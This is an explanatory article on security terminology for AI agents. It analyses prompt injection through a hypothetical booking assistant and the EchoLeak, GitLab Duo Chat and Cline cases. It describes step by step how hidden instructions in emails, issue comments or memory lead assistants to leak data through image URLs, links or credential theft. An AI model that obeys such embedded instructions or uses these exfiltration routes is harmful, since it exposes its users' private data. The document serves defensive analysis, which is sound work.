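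At a CVE Program forum on 30 July about using AI to find vulnerabilities, Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence argued that, in software generally, the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number attackers actively use (CVE Program, 2026). Ray Carney of Tenable made a similar point, adding that a CVE record identifies a vulnerability but is not enough for an organisation to decide whether to fix it first. The organisation also needs to know whether attackers are using the vulnerability and whether they can reach it in its own systems.

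Chris Nims of the bank Capital One pointed out, however, that engineers can spend longer deciding whether a vulnerability is exploitable than they would spend fixing it. The booking platform's developer could probably move the database password faster than they could run 149 test emails and check the results. Measuring the success rate makes more sense for the flaws that remain, such as the model's tendency to follow instructions in emails.

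Evidence of exploitation also goes out of date. CISA advises analysts to time-stamp their judgements, because a vulnerability's current status does not predict future attacks. CERT/CC suggests searching for new evidence as often as once a day if an organisation can automate the search.

Evidence of an attack may also be harder to recognise with agents. An SQL injection attempt often leaves an odd string in a website's logs, but a successful attack on the booking assistant could leave only a polite email and a reply to the customer. Without a record of which emails the assistant had read before each tool call, the developer may mistake a theft for routine customer service.

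## Attack vector: the route by which an attack arrives

An attack vector is the route by which an exploit reaches the system. The fraudster's vector into the booking assistant is a support email. A developer who knows the vector knows where hostile text gets in. However, authors often use the term for other parts of an attack, and one widely used standard gives it its own technical meaning.

### Vector, technique, path and surface

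IADC's *Attack Vector*, an online lexicon entry, quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 27032, which defines an attack vector as a "path or means" of gaining access to a computer or server to deliver a malicious outcome. The word "means" makes this definition loose, because it could cover prompt injection itself as well as the email that carries it. Using "vector" only for the route is clearer.

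| Term | Meaning | In the booking assistant's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack technique | A general way of attacking | Indirect prompt injection |
| Attack vector | The route by which an attack reaches the system | A support email |
| Attack path | The sequence of steps from the first input to the harm | The email steers the model, which opens the workspace file and emails the password out |
| Attack surface | All the points at which an attacker could put something in or get something out | The inbox, web pages, Telegram, stored memory, and every tool that can send data |

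Attackers can deliver the same technique through many vectors. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents that use real tools, includes 181 tests of indirect prompt injection, with the instructions hidden in files, web content, emails, chat messages, calendar entries, social media and banking records.

One vector can also be used for many techniques. A support email could contain instructions for the model, a malicious program as an attachment, or a fake invoice meant to fool the developer. A filter that looks for malicious programs would miss the other two.

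Some names mix the route with the technique. MITRE's *Phishing* describes a technique called "Spearphishing Attachment", which is named partly after its route. Van hamme and colleagues define a vector as a concrete instance of a technique in a particular system, such as "indirect prompt injection via a support email". This definition is useful for judging how likely each combination of technique and route is, but one inbox counts as two vectors if attackers can use two techniques there. Li and colleagues list indirect prompt injection itself as an attack vector. The numbers of vectors in two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers counted the same kind of thing.

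Attack paths matter because real attacks usually have several steps, and each step can look harmless by itself. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, describes five common paths. The password leak follows one of them, from outside content through the model to a tool. In another, the attacker uses one tool to set up an attack through a second, for example by having the agent write a file that it will later read.

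Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose a measure of how short the easiest path is. The analyst draws a graph in which each node is a stage of the agent's work and each arrow means that one stage can influence the next. The "privilege escalation distance" is the smallest number of arrows between any untrusted input *u* and any privileged action *π*:

PED = min dist(*u*, *π*)

In the booking assistant, an email influences the model and the model runs commands, so the distance is 2. If a separate program had to approve every command, the distance would be 3. A longer distance means more barriers, but every arrow counts the same by default. A program that approved everything would therefore increase the distance without making the assistant any safer.

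### The routes into an agent

Dehghantanha and Homayoun group entry points by the stage of the agent's work at which they matter. In one stage, retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's context. The table uses their stages and adds who can write to each route and when the agent reads it.

| Stage | Route | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it |
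| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The user's messages | The user, or anyone who gets into the user's account | Immediately |
| Prompt | Emails, web pages and calendar entries | Anyone who can send an email, publish a page or send an invitation that the calendar accepts | When a task leads the agent to open them, perhaps days later |
| Retrieval | A searchable document collection | Anyone who can edit a source, such as a public wiki, or an insider if the collection is closed | When a later question matches the planted document |
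| Tools | Tool descriptions and results | The tool's supplier, and whoever wrote the data that the tool returns | Descriptions before choosing a tool, results after using it |
| Connected services | Replies from email, cloud or payment services | The service's operator, or someone who has taken the service over | Whenever the agent uses the service |
| Memory | Notes from earlier work | The agent, and so indirectly anyone whose text it saves | In later sessions, perhaps weeks later |
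| Other agents | Messages and delegated tasks | Any agent that can join or post to the shared channel | When the message arrives |
| Supply chain | The model, plugins and other software | Their developers, or someone who has tampered with them | When the software loads or runs them |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's own categories for tools and connected services are broader. The two researchers include what a hijacked agent can do with a tool, such as running dangerous code, and note that prompt injection often makes the misuse possible. In those cases, the vector is wherever the injected text entered, and the tool is a later step in the attack.

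The assistant works with no other agents and has no calendar, so the booking platform's developer can cross out the row for other agents and ignore calendar entries. The supply chain row still applies because the assistant reads email through a plugin.

Memory can carry attacks from outside even though only the assistant writes to it, because the assistant records things that strangers have told it. This makes memory the easiest vector to misclassify as internal. Chu describes an attack called MINJA that plants entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, so making the memory files private would not stop it.

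The delay between writing a note to memory and reading it also makes an attack harder to trace. If the assistant sends out customer records on a Friday, the hostile text could have arrived a month earlier and sat in memory since then, so checking only Friday's emails could miss it. The developer needs to know where each stored note came from as well as what the assistant read that day.

### Attack Vector as a CVSS metric

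Attack Vector, usually capitalized, is also one of the metrics used to calculate a CVSS severity score. It describes how remote an attacker can be. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, defines four values for it.

| Value | Where the attacker can be | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Potentially anywhere on the Internet | Sending a malformed packet across a wide area network |
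| Adjacent | On the same local network, or physically close by | An attack over Bluetooth |
| Local | At the system's keyboard or a remote login, or relying on another person to act | Tricking someone into opening a malicious document |
| Physical | Touching the device | Plugging in a malicious peripheral |

More remote attacks score higher, on the assumption that more people could carry them out. The values say little about the route in the everyday sense. A support email and a web page are different vectors for the developer, who would defend them differently, but both could come under Network. (CVSS uses "vector" in yet another way in "vector string", a line of abbreviations recording the value of every metric.)

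The two meanings can differ widely, as they do for the malicious document. If a fraudster emails it to someone who opens it in a flawed program, the vector in the everyday sense is email. The CVSS value is Local, even though the document crossed the Internet, because the vulnerable program does not itself take data from the network and the attacker needs a person to open the file.

If the booking assistant instead opens the attachment without being asked, because customers often attach invoices, neither part of the Local definition fits well. The fraudster is not logged in to the workstation and does not rely on another person. Network seems the better value if the vulnerable system is the whole assistant, which collects its own email and accepts messages from anyone on the Internet.

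An analyst could still argue for Local if the flaw is in a separate component, such as a program the assistant uses to read PDF files. That component only reads a file, and the same file would work from a USB stick. FIRST tells analysts to assess these metrics relative to the vulnerable system, so the score also depends on which component has the flaw, which is unresolved. A large number of possible attackers doesn't rule out Local, because anyone on the Internet can also email a document to a person, and FIRST's example scores that case as Local.

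### When the agent opens the file

A separate metric, User Interaction, records whether a human user other than the attacker must take part. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that this version adds a distinction between passive and active interaction. Passive interaction is limited and involuntary, such as visiting a website that an attacker has altered. Active interaction requires the user to do something specific and conscious, such as accepting a security warning.

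An agent is not a human user, so its decision to open a file should not count as user interaction. The user interaction value then depends on what the developer does.

| How the assistant comes to open the document | Likely value |
| --- | --- |
| It opens every attachment as it arrives | None |
| The developer asks it to summarise the day's support emails | Passive |
| The developer has to accept a warning before it opens the file | Active |

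The middle case is debatable because the developer never deals with the document directly. But the developer, like the visitor to the altered website, unknowingly sets off the attack through normal use.

FIRST's wording mentions a "user-initiated process" as an alternative to a separate user. It would be too broad to read this as covering everything the assistant does because the developer started it. Somebody also started every web server, so the value None would then hardly ever apply.

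The value None produces the highest score, which is appropriate here because a person might have noticed that the invoice was odd and left it closed, whereas the assistant opens everything. None still applies if automatic opening is an optional setting, because FIRST tells analysts to assume the system is in whatever configuration the attack requires. A developer who has switched the setting off can account for that in the Environmental metrics, which adjust the score for a particular installation.

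With the person gone, however, the score has no obvious place for the possibility that the model ignores the hostile instructions. Two other metrics come close:

- **Attack Complexity** is High if the attacker must get round a security measure. Training a model to resist injected instructions might count as one. But the metric excludes the number of attempts an attack takes.
- **Attack Requirements** covers conditions outside the attacker's full control, including cases where the attacker may have to try several times. FIRST's example is a race condition, where success depends on timing. A model that picks its words partly at random is similar, though it is a stretch to call this a condition of deployment or execution.

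Two careful analysts could therefore give the same flaw different scores. It would help if they published the vector string, as FIRST requires, and reported the measured attack success rate separately. FIRST also warns in its guide that a base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

### Recording the route and the consequence separately

A developer who writes "email attack" in an incident log has recorded how the attack arrived but not what it did, and one who writes "data leak" has recorded only what it did. Li and colleagues criticise earlier lists of risks to agents for putting both kinds of label in one column, so that indirect injection, which is a route, appears beside system damage, which is an effect, as if they were alternatives.

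Their solution is a matrix that pairs five "risk entries" with seven "risk impacts", giving 35 combinations. They don't claim that all 35 are equally common or feasible. The entries include poisoned skills (skills are add-ons that give an agent new abilities).

| Risk entry | How the trouble starts | Number of tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User interaction | A malicious user gives the agent instructions directly | 46 |
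| Untrusted external content | The agent reads hostile instructions during an ordinary task | 181 |
| Compromised skills or tools | An add-on contains hidden malicious behaviour | 110 |
| Persistent memory and state | The agent's stored information is already contaminated | 104 |
| Intrinsic failures | The agent misjudges an unclear or risky task without any attacker | 55 |

The seven impacts are:

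- damage to the local environment or its availability
- loss of data or other information security failures
- contamination of the agent's memory, settings or skills
- loss of control over privileges and system defences
- network attacks and remote control
- business abuse, such as fraud or spam
- unauthorised or altered financial transactions.

The booking assistant's password leak belongs in one cell of the matrix. Adding the exact vector and technique helps, because "untrusted external content" covers both emails and web pages.

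| Field | Record |
| --- | --- |
| Risk entry | Untrusted external content |
| Attack vector | A support email |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection |
| Risk impact | Data and information security |
| What happened | The assistant emailed the database password to a stranger |

Blocking an attack vector and removing a vulnerability prevent different attacks. If the developer blocks emails from strangers, a hostile web page could still make the assistant reveal the password. If the developer instead moves the password out of the assistant's reach, the assistant can't leak it by any route, but an email could still make it delete bookings.

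Contaminated memory and poisoned skills can each appear in the matrix as an entry or an impact. Suppose a fraudster's email makes the assistant save a false note that a certain stranger is the business's accountant. The entry is external content and the impact is contaminated memory. A month later, the note leads the assistant to send that stranger the customer list. Now the entry is contaminated memory and the impact is a data leak. This one attack fills two cells, and an analyst who recorded only the second would not know that the email route was still open.

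Intrinsic failures have no attack vector because nobody is attacking. "Risk entry" is a broader term that covers these failures too, so the same record can include both accidents and attacks.

Impacts are harder to classify. Li and colleagues list privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains permissions they should not have, as an impact, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun call it an "enabler" that usually comes before the real harm. The password leak raises the same problem, because the fraudster presumably wants the password to copy the database. FIRST advises analysts using CVSS to stop at a reasonable final outcome that they are confident the attacker can achieve, which seems sensible here too. If the database accepts logins from anywhere, that outcome is the loss of the customer records.

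### Whether an outgoing channel is a vector

Stealing data requires a way in and a way out, and some analysts call both vectors. *Cybersecurity Fundamentals* (2020), a glossary, divides attack vectors into "ingress" and "egress", where egress means removing data. Van hamme and colleagues also refer to "exfiltration vectors" in their analysis of the booking assistant.

This usage encourages analysts to look for ways out of a system as carefully as ways in, and agents have some unexpected ways out. Van hamme and colleagues considered what would happen if the developer turned on OpenClaw's sandbox and cut off the sandbox's network access. Commands could no longer send data to the Internet, but the assistant could still send email, because the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox.

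The assistant's Telegram replies were another way for data to leave, even though only the developer reads them. An attacker could make the assistant include a link in a reply to an image on the attacker's server, with customer data written into the link's address. Telegram fetches the image automatically to display it, which sends the data to that server without the developer clicking anything. A developer who thought only about how attacks arrive would probably miss this leak.

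Using "vector" for both entry and exit routes makes the term ambiguous. "Vector: email" could mean that the hostile instructions arrived by email, that the stolen data left by email, or both. The developer would check incoming messages in the first case and restrict recipients in the second. Some attacks, such as one that deletes bookings, have no exit route. The CVSS Attack Vector metric doesn't cover exits, since it describes only the attacker's access to the vulnerable system.

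NIST's definition of *attack surface* covers routes both in and out, since it includes points where an attacker can try to extract data. CISA defines the surface only as the ways an adversary can enter and potentially cause damage, so an analyst who uses the term should say which meaning applies. For individual routes, the analyst can avoid the confusion by calling the way in the "attack vector" and the way out the "outgoing channel", provided that the incident log has a field for each. If the password leak had used the Telegram image, the developer would record a support email as the vector and Telegram as the outgoing channel, and would know that restricting outgoing email could not have stopped the leak.

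## Two recorded vulnerabilities in AI assistants, described term by term

In 2025, Microsoft and GitLab each published a CVE record for an AI assistant that could leak private information after reading an outsider's text. Researchers had shown that both attacks worked, but there is no public evidence that anyone used either against a real victim. In a third case, from 2026, an attacker reached real users.

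### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files, internal sites and chat history. Only employees can use it, but it also reads emails that outsiders send them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. They named the problem EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft.

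The attack had five steps, as Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains:

1. The attacker sends an email with instructions that seem to be meant for the employee. Microsoft screens emails for prompt injection with a classifier, but this email never mentions AI and gets through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches for relevant material and puts the attacker's email into the model's context alongside internal documents.
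3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. Copilot's output filter should remove links to outside sites, but it misses one way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved domains, so the address points to a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which contacts the attacker's server and passes on the data.

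The second step depends partly on luck, because Copilot has to retrieve the attacker's email from everything in the mailbox. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing a long email that repeated the instructions under headings on common workplace topics. Ravia reports that Copilot then retrieved the email for a range of questions, but gives no success rate.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Copilot could not send emails itself. Copilot therefore had fewer ways to act than the booking assistant, but displaying its answer was enough to send data out, as with the Telegram image.

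Aim Labs' first version of the attack required the employee to click a link. Another required them to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The Teams version required neither, which is why Aim Labs calls EchoLeak "zero-click". The employee still had to ask Copilot something, as they would in normal use.

### The five terms in EchoLeak

The threat was that an outsider could obtain an organisation's confidential information through Copilot. The attack vector was an email, and the image request was the channel that carried the information out. The exploit was the specific email Aim Labs wrote. Its payload was the part that asked for the most sensitive information and gave the address to send it to.

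At least four weaknesses contributed.

| Weakness | Can Microsoft repair it? |
| --- | --- |
| The model may follow instructions in an email | Not completely, with current models |
| Copilot puts outsiders' emails in the same context as internal documents | Yes, but Copilot's answers may become less useful |
| The output filter misses one way of writing links | Yes, with ordinary code |
| An approved Teams service will contact any web address | Yes, with ordinary code or settings |

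The table omits the classifier's mistake because every classifier misses some attacks, whereas the link filter had a specific gap that a programmer could close.

Ravia counts "three distinct vulnerabilities" in the main attack, while Microsoft assigned one CVE number. Microsoft's count fits the CVE rules better, because the attack needed all the flaws together. The vulnerability was that Copilot, as Microsoft ran it until May 2025, could disclose internal data after reading a stranger's email.

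Microsoft's choice of weakness entry is harder to defend. The record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw as "AI command injection". According to the change history in OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft first filed the flaw under the CWE entry for command injection, then switched in February 2026 to CWE-74, a broader entry for injection. It did not use CWE-1427, the entry written for prompts, although GitLab had used that entry four months before Microsoft published the record.

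CWE-74 covers special elements in output that another component uses. It fits the link filter fairly well, because the model's answer contained link formatting that the browser acted on, but fits the email less well, because the email's instructions were ordinary English.

Microsoft scored the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10, and NVD scored it 7.5. They agreed that an attacker could exploit it from anywhere on the Internet, without an account or any action by the user. Microsoft also judged that the harm extended beyond the vulnerable component and included a small loss of integrity, but NVD disagreed on both points.

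The user interaction value, and therefore the score, can depend on which exploit researchers happen to find. If Aim Labs had stopped at the version with a link, an analyst would presumably have recorded that the attack required user interaction and given it a lower score, even though Copilot would have been just as vulnerable to the Teams version.

### Whether anyone exploited EchoLeak

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the vulnerability in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *EchoLeak* by Reddy and Gujral has "Real-World" in its subtitle, which is consistent with that statement only if it refers to the product. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) contradicts Microsoft by describing an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration from a production environment". Aim Labs also knew of no affected customers.

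The official fields on exploitation slightly understate how far it had progressed. Microsoft marked the exploit as "unproven", although Aim Labs had a working one. CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after Aim Labs published its research. Under CERT/CC's definitions, "public PoC" looks more accurate, because Ravia's article explains the method in detail and includes key parts of the email.

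GCVE also lists an EPSS score, a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. EchoLeak's score was about 7% in November 2026. This is probably too high, since Microsoft runs the only copies of Copilot and had fixed them 18 months earlier.

### What Microsoft's fix changed

Microsoft changed Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published the CVE record on 11 June for transparency, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The record contains no details of the fix.

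Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the troublesome type of link from outside content. They also mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. Their account is second-hand and they did not test Copilot themselves, so it is fairly weak evidence.

If they are right, the first change makes it harder for an email to supply the link that carries data out. The second addresses the mixing of outsiders' emails with internal documents, at least for organisations that use the options. Neither change stops the model from following instructions in the emails it still reads.

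It is also unclear when customers could first protect themselves. Ravia writes that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but the Q&A on Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external emails. Both statements could be true if Microsoft added the setting as part of the fix, but Aim Security does not say when the setting became available.

Microsoft has since published another record for command injection in the same product, *CVE-2026-42824*. It has an almost identical description, in which an unauthorised attacker could disclose information over a network. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated this vulnerability too. It does not explain the attack in its advisory, so the attack may have used a different route from EchoLeak. Still, one would expect a second vulnerability of this kind if the EchoLeak fix closed one route but left the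 underlying weakness in place.

### The GitLab record

GitLab's assistant, Duo Chat, can answer questions about the issues in a software project. In March 2024 a researcher who uses the name joaxcar reported that an outsider could use it to steal the contents of private issues. The report, joaxcar (2024), *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat*, describes four steps:

1. The attacker posts a comment with hidden instructions on an issue in a public project.
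2. The victim asks Duo Chat about that issue.
3. Duo Chat follows the instructions, reads a private issue that the victim has permission to see, and shows the victim a harmless-looking link with the private text in its address.
4. The victim clicks the link, which sends the text to the attacker's website.

In one demonstration, joaxcar extracted an internal comment from the same issue. In another, the target was a private issue in a different project that the attacker could not access, and the victim had to ask two questions.

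The threat was that somebody could read private project information. The vector was a comment on a public issue, and the exploit was the comment's wording. joaxcar identified two weaknesses that together made the assistant vulnerable. Duo Chat treated text in comments as part of its instructions, and it created links to any outside site. joaxcar thought the first would be hard to fix and the second easy. For the second, GitLab could refuse to show links with hidden destinations, allow only links to approved sites, or warn users before they left GitLab.

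GitLab released a fix on 12 February 2025, eleven months after the report. The record, MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025), lists these affected versions of GitLab's Enterprise Edition:

- 16.0 up to, but not including, 17.6.5
- 17.7 up to, but not including, 17.7.4
- 17.8 up to, but not including, 17.8.2.

Unlike Copilot's users, organisations that ran GitLab on their own servers had to install an update, so they could tell from the version numbers whether they were at risk.

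GitLab and NVD disagreed about the severity, as GCVE's copy of the record shows.

| | GitLab | NVD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack Complexity | High | Low |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | High | None |
| CVSS score | 6.4 | 5.7 |

NVD seems right about integrity, because the attack copies private text without changing it. Attack complexity is harder to judge. joaxcar had proposed "high" because the injection worked only about one time in three and success depended on "some LLM luck". That rating is defensible because both scores use CVSS 3.1, in which this metric also covers conditions outside the attacker's control.

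If the model did not follow the instructions during testing, joaxcar could reset the chat and ask again. A real attacker would have to wait until someone asked Duo Chat about the issue and then clicked the link.

CISA listed known exploitation as "none" on 13 February 2025, the day GitLab published the record. The flaw was still a vulnerability, because someone could exploit it. The value was reasonable at the time because joaxcar's report was still restricted. That report is now public, and Russia's BDU vulnerability database, which GCVE reproduces, records that a public exploit exists. CISA's value is therefore out of date, although none of this is evidence of an attack.

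### What remained in GitLab

GitLab (2025) announced that it had "mitigated" the flaw. It used the same word for all nine vulnerabilities described in that release, including faults in ordinary code, so the word is not evidence that this repair was partial. GitLab did not say in the announcement which of joaxcar's suggestions, if any, it adopted.

Duo had another, similar flaw. Attackers could hide instructions in comments on a merge request (a proposed change to a project's code) and obtain content from private issues. The flaw affected versions 17.9 and later, according to eSecurity Planet's *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft*, so it appeared after the first fix.

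A report in GitLab's issue tracker describes an attack of this type on Duo's code reviews. The victim asks Duo to review a merge request, and Duo includes a reference to a confidential issue in its review. The attacker can read the review on the same page, and nobody has to click a link. Completely fixing Duo Chat's links would not have stopped this attack, because the data leaked through the review.

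### Different names for the same thing

The vendors, researchers and journalists often chose different terms for the same part of a case.

| What they were describing | Terms they used |
| --- | --- |
| EchoLeak as a whole | A vulnerability (Ravia), an exploit and a vulnerability (Reddy and Gujral) |
| An outsider's instructions making Copilot use internal data | A technique, a threat and a vulnerability (all Ravia) |
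| Indirect prompt injection in EchoLeak | An attack vector (*The Chronos Vulnerability*), command injection (Microsoft) |
| The image request that carried data out | An outgoing channel (Ravia) |

Journalists used the terms in other ways. SecurityWeek, in *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, uses "EchoLeak" as the name of the attack, which it says involved a vulnerability. Willison (2025), in *11th June 2025*, calls a route for stolen data an "exfiltration vector" and regards EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

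Ravia's main new term, "LLM scope violation", is the most confusing of these. A scope violation occurs when untrusted instructions make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is best understood as a violation of the security policy during an attack. Calling it a vulnerability could lead a developer to look for one faulty component, when several weaknesses together can cause it.

The three titles for the GitLab case are more useful because each describes a different part. The title of the CVE record names the weakness, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The title of GitLab's announcement names the harm and the technique. Only joaxcar's title, which mentions both prompt injection and links, includes the flaw that GitLab could easily fix.

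The weakness labels also vary. GitLab chose CWE-1427, NVD recorded that it had too little information to choose an entry, and BDU chose CWE-74 and an entry for badly encoded output. A researcher searching for prompt injection vulnerabilities by CWE-1427 alone would find GitLab's record but miss EchoLeak.

### A case with real victims

Cline is an AI coding tool. Its developers used a bot running on Anthropic's Claude to sort issues posted on Cline's GitHub page. The bot's prompt included each issue's title, so anyone who could post an issue could write instructions for the bot.

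The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and published it on 9 February 2026, after the maintainers ignored his emails. They merged a fix about 30 minutes later, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*.

On 17 February an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline on npm, a public registry of software packages. This version also installed OpenClaw, the assistant used in the booking example. The attacker had reportedly obtained credentials for publishing Cline by using prompt injection and tampering with files shared between GitHub's automated jobs. One of these credentials still worked on 17 February, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the release was available for about eight hours.

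LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post that counts about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be lower, since one machine can download a package more than once. Cline said OpenClaw was not malicious, but the attacker could have used the same access to distribute something worse.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that the attacker "exploited the same flaw" eight days after Khan published it, but the attacker probably stole the credential before the fix and used it afterwards. The maintainers deleted the vulnerable workflow on 9 February, and an account that the timeline attributes to the attacker had been posting test issues by 31 January.

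This shows the difference between the terms more clearly than either 2025 case. By 17 February the maintainers had removed the vulnerability in the bot, but the threat of a malicious release remained, because the attacker needed only a valid credential to publish one, not another exploit. To prevent it, the maintainers had to both repair the bot and revoke every credential the attacker might already have taken.

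| Term | EchoLeak | GitLab | Cline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | An outsider could obtain confidential company data | An outsider could read private issues | Someone could publish a harmful version of Cline |
| Weaknesses | The model may follow instructions in emails; outside and internal text share a context; the link filter and approved domains have gaps | The model may follow instructions in comments; the chat can link to any site | The model may follow instructions in issue titles; automated jobs share files; publishing credentials are within reach |
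| Vulnerability | Until May 2025, a stranger's email could make Copilot disclose internal data | In the affected versions, a comment could make Duo Chat put private text in an outside link | Until 9 February 2026, an issue title could start an attack that stole publishing credentials |
| Exploit | Aim Labs' test email | joaxcar's test comments | The attacker's issue title and the steps that followed |
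| Attack vector | Email | A comment on a public issue | The title of a GitHub issue |

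## Whether prompt injection is a threat, a weakness, a vulnerability or an attack

Prompt injection contributed to all three cases. The best-known lists of AI security problems classify it differently from one another, much as the vendors and journalists did.

### The label in each list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. Its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications has ranked prompt injection first in every edition, including that of August 2026. OWASP (2026) calls the entries "security risks", but the prompt injection entry defines a "prompt-injection vulnerability", according to Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing agents.

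In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which has no entry called prompt injection. The nearest entry is "Agent Goal Hijack", which Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, defines in the slide presentation *Agentic Security*.

Two other references, MITRE ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2, treat prompt injection as something an attacker does. ATLAS is a catalogue of the ways adversaries attack AI systems, and NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

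| List | Label | Meaning in brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 | Risk and vulnerability | Input alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, 2025 | No entry of its own; part of "Agent Goal Hijack" | Attackers manipulate an agent's input to alter its goals |
| MITRE ATLAS | Technique | An adversary crafts prompts that make a model act in unintended ways |
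| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 | Attack | An attacker gives the model instructions directly or plants them in content it will read |
| CWE | Weakness, under the name of CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts in a way that lets the model confuse outside input with the developer's directives |

### Four answers, tested against the definitions

The argument for calling prompt injection an "attack technique" is that somebody performs it, for example by sending the booking assistant a hostile email. Calling it a technique also explains how people could use it against Copilot, Duo Chat and Cline's bot, although the three products had different flaws.

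OWASP's definition of prompt injection does not require an attacker. Input from a legitimate user also counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Suppose a customer forwards an old email thread that ends "please send this to everyone on the list", and the booking assistant sends it to every customer. Neither the developer nor the customer intended this, so it was not an attack. The developer would want to prevent such accidents as well as attacks, but the accident would be better recorded under another name, because "injection" suggests that somebody put the instructions there on purpose.

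An agent can be open to prompt injection without prompt injection itself being a vulnerability, just as burglary is not a flaw in a house that is open to it. OWASP's wording describes a vulnerability that "occurs" when input changes the model's behaviour, but the booking assistant, which is open to prompt injection, has its flaw before any fraudster writes to it. The wording also covers harmless changes, such as answering in rhyme, which the CVE rules exclude.

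Those who call prompt injection a weakness point out that all current language models lack a boundary between instructions and data, as OWASP acknowledges in the 2026 entry. The missing boundary fits MITRE's definition of a weakness, but it only makes prompt injection possible and is not prompt injection itself.

The language model's weakness is also only part of the cause. Respan lists a shared context, persistent memory and access to tools as properties of deployed systems that make prompt injection worse. The booking platform's developer could remove the memory or restrict the tools. Calling the whole problem a weakness of language models makes those choices easy to overlook.

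Of the four terms, "threat" depends most on whose definition one uses. Under NIST's definition, an outsider slipping instructions into the assistant's email is a threat event because it could cause harm. Under Bejtlich's, it is not a threat, because only a party can be one. Even under NIST's definition, "prompt injection" is a poor entry in a list of threats, since it names neither the person responsible nor the harm. The developer is worried about a fraudster copying the customer records, which could also happen through a stolen password.

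"Attack technique" is therefore the best term for prompt injection. "Threat", "weakness" and "vulnerability" each describe something closely related, which a writer can name separately instead of calling it all "prompt injection".

| What the writer wants to say | Clearer wording |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody may try it | Prompt injection is an attack technique |
| This agent is open to it | The booking assistant has a vulnerability that prompt injection can exploit |
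| Many products share the cause | Language models lack a boundary between instructions and data, which is a weakness |
| It could do harm | A fraudster could use prompt injection to copy the customer records, which is a threat |

### The verbal part of the disagreement

This rewording removes much of the disagreement. Security writers often use one phrase for both an act and a system's openness to it, as with "SQL injection". IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* has "attack" in its title and "prompt injection vulnerability" in its text, and both make sense in context. An analyst who uses ATLAS and one who uses OWASP's list could agree on every fact about the booking assistant.

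Whole lists can be labelled just as loosely. OWASP also publishes AIVSS, a scoring system for agents, and introduces the ten items it scores as "threats", "vulnerability categories" and "risks" within two sentences. Readers will probably still understand the general point, but they can't tell from the label whether an item is something to watch for or to repair.

### Who has to fix it, and whether anyone can

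Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone defined the terms the same way, because each label suggests who should respond and how. If prompt injection is a technique, nobody owns it or can patch it, so a security team looks for attempts and limits the damage. If it is a vulnerability, someone is responsible for it, usually the product's developer, and customers expect them to release a fix. If it is a weakness in how models work, addressing it would mainly be a job for the companies that train them.

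OWASP mostly takes the application developer's point of view. It defines prompt injection by comparing the model's behaviour with what that developer intended. Its main recommendation, like David C's, is to restrict what the model can do, because some injections will succeed. That advice is the same whatever the problem is called. Whether a model developer could build a reliable boundary is a technical question, and the choice of label doesn't affect the answer. If one did, application developers could safely relax some of these restrictions.

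The label can also affect how people look for the problem. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe a testing tool from the Chinese company Tencent that sorts findings into four layers:

- An AI server open to the internet is an exposure, which a scanner can recognise from a known signature.
- A flaw in a tool's source code is a vulnerability, which somebody has to find by analysing the code.
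- An agent that a stranger can talk into revealing its instructions has a weakness, which appears only when a tester interacts with it.
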